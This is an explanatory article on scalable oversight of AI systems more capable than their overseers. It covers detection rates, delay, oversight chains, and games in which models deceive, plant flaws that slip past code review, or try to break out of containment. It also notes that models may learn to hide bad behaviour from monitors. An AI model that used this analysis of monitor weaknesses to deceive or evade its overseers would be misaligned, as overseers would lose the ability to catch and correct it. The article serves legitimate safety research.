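# Overseeing AI systems more capable than the overseer: the effects of limited detection, delay and intervention capacity

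## What a weaker overseer has to do, and what limits it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better than its overseer at the task. The overseer can be a person, another AI model or an institution, as long as it observes the system, judges its behaviour and can intervene. Dario Amodei and colleagues introduced the term in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where they were mostly concerned that people have too little time to evaluate a system's work thoroughly. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot could grade its work properly by inspecting the office for a few hours, but couldn't do this for every example the robot learns from. Training therefore relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, so a robot can get full marks by pushing the dirt under a rug.

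Later work focused less on overseers' limited attention and more on their limited ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Limited attention and limited ability need different remedies. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of problems with training AI on people's ratings, classes mistakes from haste or carelessness as tractable. It classes the difficulty of evaluating hard tasks as fundamental, because people can give poor feedback on them even with perfect information and plenty of time.

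People could avoid the problem by using AI only for work they can check themselves, but they would lose much of its value. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI at the human level, and they expect supervision to get harder as the capability gap widens. They give the example of a person grading a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. A spectator who plays worse than AlphaGo has no good way to tell whether an odd-looking move is a blunder or will win the game.

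Research on overseeing more capable AI systems is ahead of published practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there has been progress in limited scenarios, but that there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### Ways of being weaker

An overseer can lack skill, information, time or computing power. Bowman and colleagues tested limits on skill and time. To test a lack of skill, they gave people multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often call for specialist knowledge. To test a lack of time, they gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. In both tests, participants could consult an AI assistant that often made mistakes. People with the assistant beat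 the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points.

In each group of five, one participant beat the model's best result, so Bowman and colleagues excluded that person and reported results from only four people per task. On the exam questions, the excluded participant scored 84% unaided and the others scored 57%. On the timed reading task, the scores were 89% and 49%. Whether an overseer is weaker therefore depends on the person, the system and the task.

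An overseer can lack information without being less capable. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) distinguishes a judge who is a less capable model than the debaters from a judge who is the same model but cannot see the text that holds the answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024) had weaker language models judge debates in which two stronger ones competed to convince the judge. Debate beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge lacked information that the debaters had, but results were mixed on tasks without that information gap. A method that compensates for an overseer's missing information may therefore do little to compensate for a lack of skill.

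Theorists model a weaker overseer as one with less computing power. In the early set-up described in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the human can solve only problems in P, roughly those a computer can solve in reasonable time, while the AI can solve problems in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe contains far harder ones. The human can still oversee the AI because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, finding an assignment of true and false that satisfies a long list of conditions may take enormous effort, but once the AI provides one, the human only has to check each condition. According to the same paper, real systems are unlikely to fit this model. An AI that seems to solve such hard problems has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in the world, so a theory of oversight also has to explain how the AI comes to learn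 the right thing.

Experiments have to use imperfect stand-ins for the capability gap between the overseer and the AI system. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) combines judges without expertise in the subject, models chosen by their benchmark scores, and a direct measurement of the judges' accuracy before the debate. Other researchers use Elo ratings, which are skill scores computed from wins and losses.

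### The oversight loop

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a control loop. Overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and the effects of the intervention come back to them as new information. One of their worked cases is a hospital tool that examines CT scans of the head for bleeding. With a step added for choosing among cases, the loop runs like this:

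1. The system acts: the tool marks a region of a scan and gives a probability of bleeding.
2. The overseer observes: a radiologist looks at the scan and the tool's output.
3. The overseer judges whether the output is acceptable. Detection succeeds or fails here.
4. The overseer chooses which cases get further review or action. Intervention capacity limits how many, and targeting settles which.
5. The overseer intervenes, by correcting the report or by suspending the tool for some patients.
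6. The system changes or carries on, and the next scan arrives.

Gaube and colleagues point out that detection can fail because the relevant information never reaches the overseer, or because the overseer doesn't notice it or misreads it.

Delay, written Δ, is the time from the action until the response takes effect, and is not a separate step. If a radiologist spots a bleed one minute after it was missed, and the corrected report reaches the ward an hour after that, Δ is 61 minutes.

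Intervention capacity is the number of cases an overseer can review or act on in a given time, and targeting is the rule that decides which cases those are. Targeting often comes before judgement as well as after it, because somebody has to decide which cases a person opens. Shah and colleagues propose layered AI monitoring, in which a monitor that uses few resources checks everything and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable monitor that uses more.

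To intervene, an overseer must be able to act and must have a workable action available. Gaube and colleagues call the first condition "oversight capability" and the second "intervention feasibility". Capability depends on the overseer's authority, skill, willingness, accurate understanding of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Feasibility depends on the effort and money the action takes, how often and how urgently the overseer must use it, the harm a wrong intervention could do, and the rules that govern it. A senior radiologist may have full authority to suspend the scanning tool, but doing so is hardly feasible if the hospital has nobody to read the scans by hand that night.

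Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, show how oversight can become infeasible for AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. A kill-switch works only if someone can specify in advance the events that should trigger it, which is often impossible when an agent works in novel situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none. Hiring a better-qualified overseer would not solve either problem.

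### Two uses for a verdict

An overseer's verdict can be used to train the system, as a label, reward or critique that shapes how it behaves later, or to stop or repair an action now. Much scalable oversight research focuses on training, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes. The overseer of a deployed system, however, is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

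Mistakes and delays have different effects depending on whether the overseer's judgment is used to trigger an intervention or to train the system. An overseer who wrongly approves a payment lets one bad payment through. If the same approval is used in training, it rewards whatever behavior produced the payment, and the system may repeat that behavior in cases the overseer never sees. The system can still learn from a training signal that arrives a day late, but an intervention triggered after the money has gone can at best begin to repair the damage.

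Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to keep a monitor's verdicts out of training, because the system could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how verdicts given for oversight can end up being used for training without anyone planning it. Users approve an agent's actions one prompt at a time, and developers may later count those approvals as evidence of success. Tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, so training on their approvals would favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even rarer. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop and have not measured it, though training on human feedback is already standard practice.

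### Counting what gets through

Suppose a cashier checks 1,000 banknotes in a week and 20 of them are forgeries. The base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, is 2%. She flags 15 of the 20 forgeries, a detection rate of 75%, and 49 of the 980 genuine notes, a false-alarm rate of 5%. She could catch more forgeries by flagging every note that feels slightly off, but she would also raise more false alarms. The share of flagged notes that are forgeries depends on the base rate as well as on these two rates.

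Oversight by a given overseer holds when bad behaviour stays below a stated level. Suppose the shop can tolerate forgeries getting through on up to 1% of notes. When the cashier checks every note, five forgeries get through, or 0.5%, and oversight holds. If she has time to check only 400 notes, picked at random, she will meet eight forgeries on average and catch six. Fourteen get through, or 1.4%, and oversight fails. If she spends the same 400 checks on high-value notes, and 16 of the 20 forgeries are among them, she catches 12. Eight get through, or 0.8%, and oversight holds again. In all three cases she catches three-quarters of the forgeries she checks. But if she does all her checking after closing time, all 20 forgeries get through, however many she detects, because the customers have already left.

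The answer also depends on how oversight is judged. Gaube and colleagues judge it by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. On that measure, one forged fifty could matter more than several forged fives, so a shop could catch most forgeries and still do badly.

Measures can disagree much more sharply than that. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. They resolved the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), with a range from 8% on one task to 75% on another. On 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Typing speed and cursor movement did not separate success from failure, and people who resolved the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing. The resolution rate combines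 noticing a defect with repairing it, so it is not a pure detection rate, but it is much closer to what an employer would care about than the confidence scores are.

False alarms need the same care, because the harm they do depends on the setting. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of AI supervisors watching AI agents at work, counts a false alarm whenever the supervisor intervenes on a run that was going to succeed. One supervisor, GPT-6 Luna, did so on 8 of 25 successful runs. These interruptions did little harm because the agent still completed the task. The same rate could be intolerable where an interruption cancels an operation or freezes an account.

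### Why capability may strain every limit at once

A more capable system may make errors that are harder to spot, and it may also act faster and produce more output. Each of these affects a different part of the oversight loop.

Plausible errors are harder for an overseer to catch. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily identified faulty code when the supplied checks failed, but often missed it when the checks passed. The experiment varied the defects and not the agent's ability, so it does not show whether stronger agents make more of these errors.

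When a system acts faster, any given delay matters more because more happens before the response takes effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* noted that an agent may act too fast for people to judge its actions, and that it would need something safe to do while it waited. Greater output uses up intervention capacity, so more depends on how well the overseer targets what remains. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before a failure reveals it, since reviewers under pressure may keep approving by reflex.

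A large volume of output could also lower detection by leaving reviewers less time for each case. Participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The study did not control how long they spent, however, so the longer reviews may partly reflect people who had already found something to fix.

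Some of these limits may ease. Shah and colleagues argue that AI monitors can work at a scale that human reviewers cannot, and that better AI should make better monitors. A more capable system might also make fewer mistakes, which would lower the base rate. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseer AIs, and that giving weaker overseers more computing power, or having strong systems debate, might not scale to superhuman systems.

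We can't determine by argument alone which effect is stronger. A test would take an overseer with a known detection rate, delay, intervention capacity and targeting rule, and measure whether bad behaviour stays below a stated level as the capability gap widens. If it doesn't, the test would also need to identify which of those four limits became inadequate first.

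## How oversight success changes as the capability gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is probably the fullest attempt so far to measure how oversight depends on the capability gap. The researchers had language models compete in four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They used the results to estimate how well a weak overseer would do against a much stronger adversary, both directly and through a chain of intermediate overseers. Estimated success is low when the gap is large, though it varies with the task.

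### Two ratings for each model

Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini, after the escape artist. A model may be good at catching deception and bad at deceiving, or the reverse, so every model plays both parts and gets two Elo ratings, E_G as overseer and E_H as adversary. The chance that the overseer wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the ratings. If they are equal, the exponent is zero and the overseer wins half its games. If the adversary is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1, so p = 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. A deficit of 200 points gives the overseer a 24% chance, and a deficit of 800 points gives it a 1% chance. The 400 in the formula is a convention from chess.

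Engels and colleagues had each overseer play each adversary, recorded the win rate for each pairing, and searched for the ratings that best predicted those win rates. With 14 models, this reduces up to 196 win rates to 28 ratings. If one overseer is unusually weak against one particular adversary, the ratings mostly average that out.

Elo ratings also mean little outside the group of players that produced them. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of game-playing programs, reports that the ratings of unchanged programs could shift significantly when the researchers changed which other programs took part. Two overseers rated 1,200 in different studies may therefore differ in ability.

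### From general ability to skill at a task

To measure models' general capability, which task ratings don't show, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. These are also Elo scores, so a 400-point lead means voters prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

The win formula uses the task gap, which is the adversary's lead over the overseer in the game itself. This differs from the general gap, which is the difference between two models' Arena scores.

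Engels and colleagues link general ability to task skill with a curve that has two plateaus. Below some level of general ability, g₁, a model can't really play the game, and its task rating stays at a low value, E₁. Above a higher level, g₂, it plays as well as the game allows, and its rating stays at E₂. Between the two, the rating rises in a straight line:

task rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁), where α = (E₂ − E₁)/(g₂ − g₁)

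The slope α is the number of task points a model gains for each extra point of general ability. Overseers and adversaries have separate curves, so one side can gain more than the other as models improve.

The first test of the idea used a game in which two players take turns counting up by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and the ratings showed both plateaus with a rise between them. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. Once models had learned this, the first player's rating settled above the second player's, and further ability didn't help the second player. An overseer in a position like the first player's could keep its advantage over an adversary of any ability, provided that performance on the task really has a ceiling.

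### Four oversight games

The conference abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (NeurIPS 2025) reports estimated oversight success rates ranging from 9.4% to 51.7% across the four main games at a general capability gap of 400 points.

| Game | How the overseer wins | Side that gains more from added capability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | The villagers vote out the hidden adversary | Overseer | 13.5% |
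| Debate | The judge picks the correct side | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Code review | No working flaw gets past the overseer | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargame | The overseer keeps an AI from breaking out | Overseer | 9.4% |

In Mafia, five villagers play against one Mafia member whose identity they don't know. The Mafia member eliminates a player each night. Each day the survivors hold three rounds of discussion about their suspicions and then vote one player out. The Mafia member wins when only one villager remains, so two wrong votes lose the villagers the game. Both sides got better roughly in line with general ability, and the villagers improved faster. Engels and colleagues warn that this could change with other line-ups, such as several Mafia members who can collude.

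In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers to a question for three rounds. A judge then picks a side from the transcript, without seeing the article that holds the answer. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four datasets. On all four, more capable judges did better, while debaters' ratings hardly changed with capability. Because one debater argues for the correct answer, added skill may help the honest side as much as the dishonest one, so the flat ratings don't rule out that more capable models are better at deceiving.

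For the code game, Engels and colleagues started from 225 programs that solve competition-level problems. The adversary tries to plant a working flaw in each program, and the overseer judges five times whether the program contains one, with the majority deciding. More capable adversaries produced working flaws more often, but those flaws were no more likely to escape the overseer. The adversary's rating therefore rises with capability because it succeeds more often in planting a working flaw. Its rating starts below the overseer's but climbs faster, so a future adversary could overtake an equally capable overseer.

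The wargame is a simulated crisis at a fictional company called OpenMind. One model plays the company's AI, which is trying to break out, and the other tries to contain it over a series of turns. A narrator judges what happens. Here too, the overseer gained more from added capability.

### What the 400-point estimates mean

These four success rates are extrapolated. The largest gap in general capability in the experiments was 274 points, between the strongest of the 14 models, with an Arena score of 1377, and the weakest, with 1103. To reach 400, Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that neither side plateaus. They also assumed that the overseer uses the best number of steps in a chain of overseers, which may be more than one.

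Two of the estimates are close to the 9% from the win formula, but only by coincidence. The formula gives 9% for a *task* gap of 400 points, whereas the table's estimates are for a *general* gap of 400. The same general gap can produce a large task gap in one game and a small one in another.

Debate's 51.7% success rate is less exceptional than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would pick the correct side half the time. The rate is only 1.7 points above chance, or about 3% of the way from chance to a perfect record.

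Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win the other three games, but this is doubtful for Mafia. Suppose the villagers ignored all discussion and drew lots each day to decide whom to remove. If the game opens with a night, they would draw from five players on the first day and, if they missed, from three on the second. They would find the Mafia member 47% of the time, or 37.5% if the game opens with a day. Both rates are far higher than the estimated 13.5%. A much stronger adversary may be able to talk the villagers into removing one another, in which case they would do better to ignore the discussion. Or the straight lines may stop being a good description somewhere before 400 points. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

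### Nested oversight

A capability gap that is too large to oversee in one step may be manageable in several smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and it succeeds only if every step does.

In an example where both slopes are 1, each point of general ability adds one point of task skill for both the overseer and the target model. If the target model is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability and 400 points ahead at the task, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time.

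An adversary with the same general ability as the first overseer is 1,000 general points below the target, so its task rating is also 1,000 points lower. The target was 400 points ahead of the overseer on the task, so this adversary is 600 points behind. The task therefore favours the overseer by 600 points when both sides are equally capable. Because the two slopes are the same, every later overseer in the chain has the same advantage over an adversary of its own level.

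In a chain of n equal steps, each adversary is 1,000/n general points above its overseer. That uses up part of the 600-point advantage and leaves a task gap of 1,000/n − 600 at each step. With two steps, the gap is 500 − 600 = −100, so the overseer is 100 points ahead. It wins 64% of the time, and it wins twice in a row 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of the time. For any general gap D and task gap T, with both slopes at 1, the formula for the whole chain is

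p(n) = [1 + 10^((T − D + D/n)/400)]^(−n)

For D = 1,000 and T = 400, it gives these results:

| Steps | Adversary's task lead at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | −100 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | −267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | −350 | 88% | 61% |
| 5 | −400 | 91% | 62% |
| 6 | −433 | 92% | 62% |
| 7 | −457 | 93% | 61% |
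| 20 | −550 | 96% | 44% |

Shorter steps are easier, but more of them are needed. Even an infinitely small step would succeed only 97% of the time here, because an overseer with a 600-point advantage still sometimes loses. Beyond six steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the gain from easier steps.

The chain helps only because the task favours the overseer to begin with. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best if equally capable models are evenly matched (T equals D). The same holds when the task strongly favours the adversary. When the task overwhelmingly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of general gap.

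When overseers and adversaries gain from capability at different rates, the best number of oversight steps changes as the gap grows. In Mafia, debate and the wargame, overseers gain more than adversaries do, so later steps get easier and longer chains work better at larger gaps. In the code game, the adversary gains more. Two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but beyond that a single step is best again, because an intermediate overseer would have worse odds than the first one did.

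### Whether the steps are independent

Multiplying the chances assumes the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and they acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or partly cancel.

If each of the five steps keeps its 91% chance of success, dependence between them can lower the whole chain's chance of success only from 62%, the figure for independent steps, to about 55%. That minimum occurs when no two failures fall in the same run. If all the failures fall in the same runs, the chain succeeds 91% of the time, so shared weaknesses could make the 62% estimate too low. This reassurance does not hold if an undetected failure at one step lowers the chance of success at the next.

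*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of systems that help to improve their own successors, warns that reviews whose evidence isn't independent can undermine oversight, and that failures can persist from one model to the next when interventions don't work. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge in a chain sees only what the previous judge passes on, a later judge can't have any information that an earlier one lacked. This proof applies to nested oversight only when an overseer relies on its predecessor's report instead of examining the next model for itself.

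### Whether an overseen model can be trusted

The assumption that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has succeeded is harder to defend. When the villagers vote out a Mafia member, they catch an adversary but don't turn it into a reliable villager. In the experiments, a model changes sides when the researchers give it a different prompt, so the games never test whether a model that has been overseen can then be trusted as an overseer, which the whole chain depends on. A real chain would need some way to correct a model it has caught, or to establish that a model had nothing to hide.

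Even a small chance that a promoted model is untrustworthy noticeably lowers the chance of success. In the five-step example, four models have to be promoted before the last step. If each promotion produced a trustworthy overseer 95% of the time, the chance of success would fall from 62% to about 51%, and a four-step chain would be slightly more likely to succeed than a five-step one. The 95% rate is only an illustration, since Engels and colleagues don't estimate it and their games couldn't be used to estimate it.

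The opinion piece *alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to relying on such chains at all. It argues that AI companies which plan to have slightly superhuman AI align its successors are admitting that they can't solve the problem themselves. They would be tackling a problem of unknown difficulty with an untried method. That doesn't show the method will fail, but it is a good reason not to treat a chain as a proven fallback.

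### Can a well-chosen task save the overseer?

Read optimistically, the results of Engels and colleagues suggest that developers can choose which tasks to use for oversight. In three of the four games, overseers gained more from added capability than adversaries did. A developer could measure how quickly each side improves with capability on a candidate task, prefer tasks that favour the overseer, and then calculate how many oversight steps to use.

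With the task gap held at 400 points, the formula gives a best possible chance of successful oversight of 9% when the general gap is 400 points, 62% when it is 1,000 and 96% when it is 1,500. The chance rises because these are three different tasks, each more favourable to the overseer than the last. If a model is 1,500 points more capable in general but only 400 points ahead at the task, then the task would give the overseer a 1,100-point advantage over a model of equal general ability.

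For one fixed task, however, oversight succeeds less often as the general capability gap widens. With the 600-point advantage from the worked example, the best chain succeeds about 79% of the time at a general gap of 500 points, 62% at 1,000 and 39% at 2,000. Doubling the gap roughly squares the chance of success, because the overseer needs about twice as many steps of the same difficulty. A better task slows the decline but doesn't stop it unless the adversary eventually plateaus.

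To oversee a model 1,000 general points stronger with 99% reliability, the task would have to favour the overseer by about 1,280 points. With that advantage, the overseer would beat an equally capable adversary roughly 1,600 times for every loss. There is no evidence that any of the four games comes close to favouring the overseer this much, and 99% is a low standard for a dangerous technology. Engels and colleagues point out that the United States requires civilian aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours.

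An oversight chain that works 62% of the time would work twice in a row only 38% of the time. If any failure is permanent, a developer's overall chance of success therefore depends on how often it has to rely on the chain, as well as on the chance of success each time.

Developers can also choose the oversight method. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that its alternative to debate, in which models work through their disagreement for a weaker judge, gave better accuracy in 10 of 12 conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate beat a simpler method in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Developers can test in advance whether a pairing meets these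 two conditions.

On balance, the doubtful reading is more convincing for very large gaps. The hopeful reading offers developers a way to address moderate gaps, but it depends on finding tasks where the overseer has a large and lasting advantage. A purely mathematical model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points in a similar direction. In that model, except in a borderline case, the growth exponents determine whether oversight keeps pace with capability in the long run, rather than the fixed share of effort devoted to oversight.

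### Limits of the evidence

The adversaries in these games were instructed to deceive. A model trained to deceive, or one with its own reasons to, might be considerably better at it. Engels and colleagues say that fine-tuning the adversaries would have been more realistic, but they couldn't fine-tune many of the models, which were proprietary. Models can also refuse the instructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play the wargame so often that the researchers left it out, and a model that refuses less often could be mistaken for a weak adversary.

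The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o. The team ran most of the games between February and April 2025. Chatbot Arena may also be a poor measure of the differences between these models, because voters reward answers they like. Engels and colleagues suspect that this is why some models' performance in the counting game was out of line with their general scores.

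The ratings aren't very precise either. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calculates that detecting a 50-point Elo difference from win rates alone takes 356 games per pairing, since the better player would win only about 57% of them. Engels and colleagues used 20 debate questions from each dataset, so a single pairing in their study gives only a rough estimate. Pooling all the pairings makes the ratings much more precise, but a small error in the slope still leads to larger prediction errors as researchers extend the line beyond the models they tested.

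Every overseer in the study was an AI model, and a person might do better or worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found a difference between human and AI judges. It kept the debater the same and varied only the judge, so the debater can't explain the difference.

Nobody appears to have repeated the four games with newer models. The closest follow-up is a forum post, *Evaluating red team and blue team capability for AI control*, which rates newer models separately as monitors and as attackers. Which side gained faster depended on how much effort went into the prompts, though the error bars were wide. If that result holds up, the slopes in the four games may partly reflect the prompts.

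### What a win rate hides

Suppose three overseers each stop 40% of the attacks they face. The first notices only 40% of attacks but stops every one it notices. The second notices 80% but responds too late to half of those. The third notices every attack in time but can act on only 40% of them. All three have the same win rate and would get the same Elo rating against the same adversary, but better detection would not help the third.

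These causes matter to different degrees in the four games. In Mafia, a villager can suspect the right player and still lose because the others don't agree or because the group has already made its one allowed mistake. In the code game, the overseer can win without detecting anything if the adversary fails to produce a working flaw. The win formula leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who declared every program faulty would never lose to a planted flaw, even though nobody could ship any software.

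A loss also doesn't prove that the overseer lacked ability. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine models served as monitors on a task that a 20-line program can do perfectly. On average, they fell 39 points short of the best possible accuracy. The researchers found no link between a model's shortfall and its capability, although a sample of nine models could reveal only a large effect. When seven of the models were given a procedure to follow, their mean accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. A win rate alone would have made these monitors look incapable of the task, although much of their shortfall came from a lack of instructions.

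The games used by Engels and colleagues also don't test how well an overseer chooses which cases to check, because each overseer faces only one contest at a time. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), which proposes a theory of how to distribute oversight among AI systems, notes that scaling results like theirs lack such a theory.

Other studies of deception games have begun to examine deception and its detection separately from who wins. *WOLF* (2025) observes that earlier work often reported wins and eliminations without recording which statements were lies or which lies the players caught. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave transcripts of Mafia games to a separate model that didn't know the roles and asked it to name the Mafia players. This measures how well the Mafia players hid their roles, regardless of who won.

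*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) uses a smaller version of Mafia to score three abilities separately: deceiving the others, detecting the deceiver, and getting the others to believe a true accusation. In one game, a detective identified the Mafia member but waited before telling anyone. The delay made the villagers distrust the claim, and the Mafia member survived. Win rate alone would not distinguish this loss from one in which nobody suspected the Mafia member.

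## How accurately a weaker overseer detects bad work

An overseer can act only on the bad behaviour it notices, so its detection rate limits what the rest of the oversight loop can achieve. Most experiments on weak overseers report only a single accuracy score, which combines the detection rate with the false-alarm rate.

### Scores and thresholds

Suppose an overseer gives every action a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. An AI monitor may output this score directly. A human reviewer has something vaguer, such as how uneasy a piece of work makes them. Harmful actions tend to score higher than acceptable ones, but the scores overlap because some harmful actions look innocent and some acceptable ones look odd.

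In the simplest model, the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. Measure the scores in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, and put the average acceptable action at 0 and the average harmful action at d. If the threshold is t, then

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

detection rate = 1 − Φ(t − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The threshold appears in both formulas, so lowering it raises both rates and raising it lowers both. The separation d appears only in the second. An overseer with a larger d can catch more harmful actions without raising more false alarms, and no choice of threshold can achieve that.

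| False-alarm rate | Detection rate when d = 3.6 | Detection rate when d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 64% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 69% | 14% |

A more capable system could reduce the separation, d, by making its bad work look more like its good work. If d fell from 3.6 to 2, the overseer would have to flag about 24% of acceptable actions to still catch 90% of harmful ones.

Telling an overseer to be more suspicious mostly lowers its threshold for flagging work as bad. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) describes a chess experiment that shows the harm this can do. Four language-model agents played against a chess engine, discussing and voting on each move. In some games, one of the four was an imposter that argued for a weak move. Results were measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

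When there was no imposter, warning the agents that there might be one cut their median final advantage from 198 centipawns to about 46. Honest agents accused each other, and some accused themselves. Against the most damaging imposters, the same warning turned a median deficit of about 284 into an advantage of 145. If the medians are treated as averages, the warning is worthwhile when more than about a quarter of games contain an imposter. That figure is very rough, since each median comes from only 20 games, and the warned agents oddly did better with an imposter than without one.

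### Why most alerts are false when harm is rare

Consider an AI system that takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. Its overseer has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would be very good by the standards of the experiments described below. The overseer flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions and 1% of the 9,990 acceptable ones, or about 100. Only 9 of the 109 alerts, about 8%, are for harmful actions.

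If b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

If the system took 100 harmful actions a day instead of 10, 48% of the alerts would be real, compared with fewer than 1% if it took only one. So as the system takes fewer harmful actions, each alert is less likely to be real, even though the overseer is just as accurate.

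The overseer could raise its threshold until half its alerts were correct. With d at 3.6, its detection rate would fall to about 65%, and three or four harmful actions would get through each day instead of one.

Accuracy is a misleading measure when harm is this rare. The overseer in the example judges 99.0% of actions correctly, but an overseer who never flags anything would be right 99.9% of the time. Researchers often avoid this problem by testing judges on questions where right and wrong answers are equally common, but this makes a judge look better than it would in deployment. A judge who correctly classifies 75% of harmful actions and 75% of acceptable ones would catch seven or eight of the ten harmful actions and raise about 2,500 false alarms, so roughly one alert in 330 would be real.

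### Weak models judging stronger ones

Few studies have compared judges of different strengths on as many tasks as the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, though the models are old and the experiments are now mostly of historical interest. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets, and every question had two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small model Gemma 7B.

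More capable models were generally better judges, but they did not consistently benefit more from hearing a debate. On text questions where judge and debaters had the same information, Gemma 7B did better answering alone than after a debate, probably because it was too weak to follow the arguments. GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debaters as capable as itself, did worse with debate. An overseer may therefore need to be fairly close in capability to the system it oversees to benefit from that system's arguments.

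Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this information.

The researchers tested consultancy as well as debate. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In one version, the consultant argued for the answer it had picked as correct, and it was right on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. The judges accepted its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

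The bell curves for the scores of right and wrong answers almost coincided. A judge who agreed with the consultant on every reading question would score 88% without catching any errors. Much the same can happen with human judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that, in earlier experiments on consultancy, many human errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

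When a second model argued against the first model's chosen answer, judges caught far more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Some of the increase in wrong answers caught may come from a lower threshold for rejecting answers, since hearing an objection makes any answer look more doubtful. On the reading questions, overall accuracy was lower with the second model than without it.

In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues found that asking weak judges to reason step by step before answering made no difference or reduced their accuracy, and that three rounds of argument were no better than one. They suspected that judges who reasoned for themselves ignored better reasoning from the stronger models.

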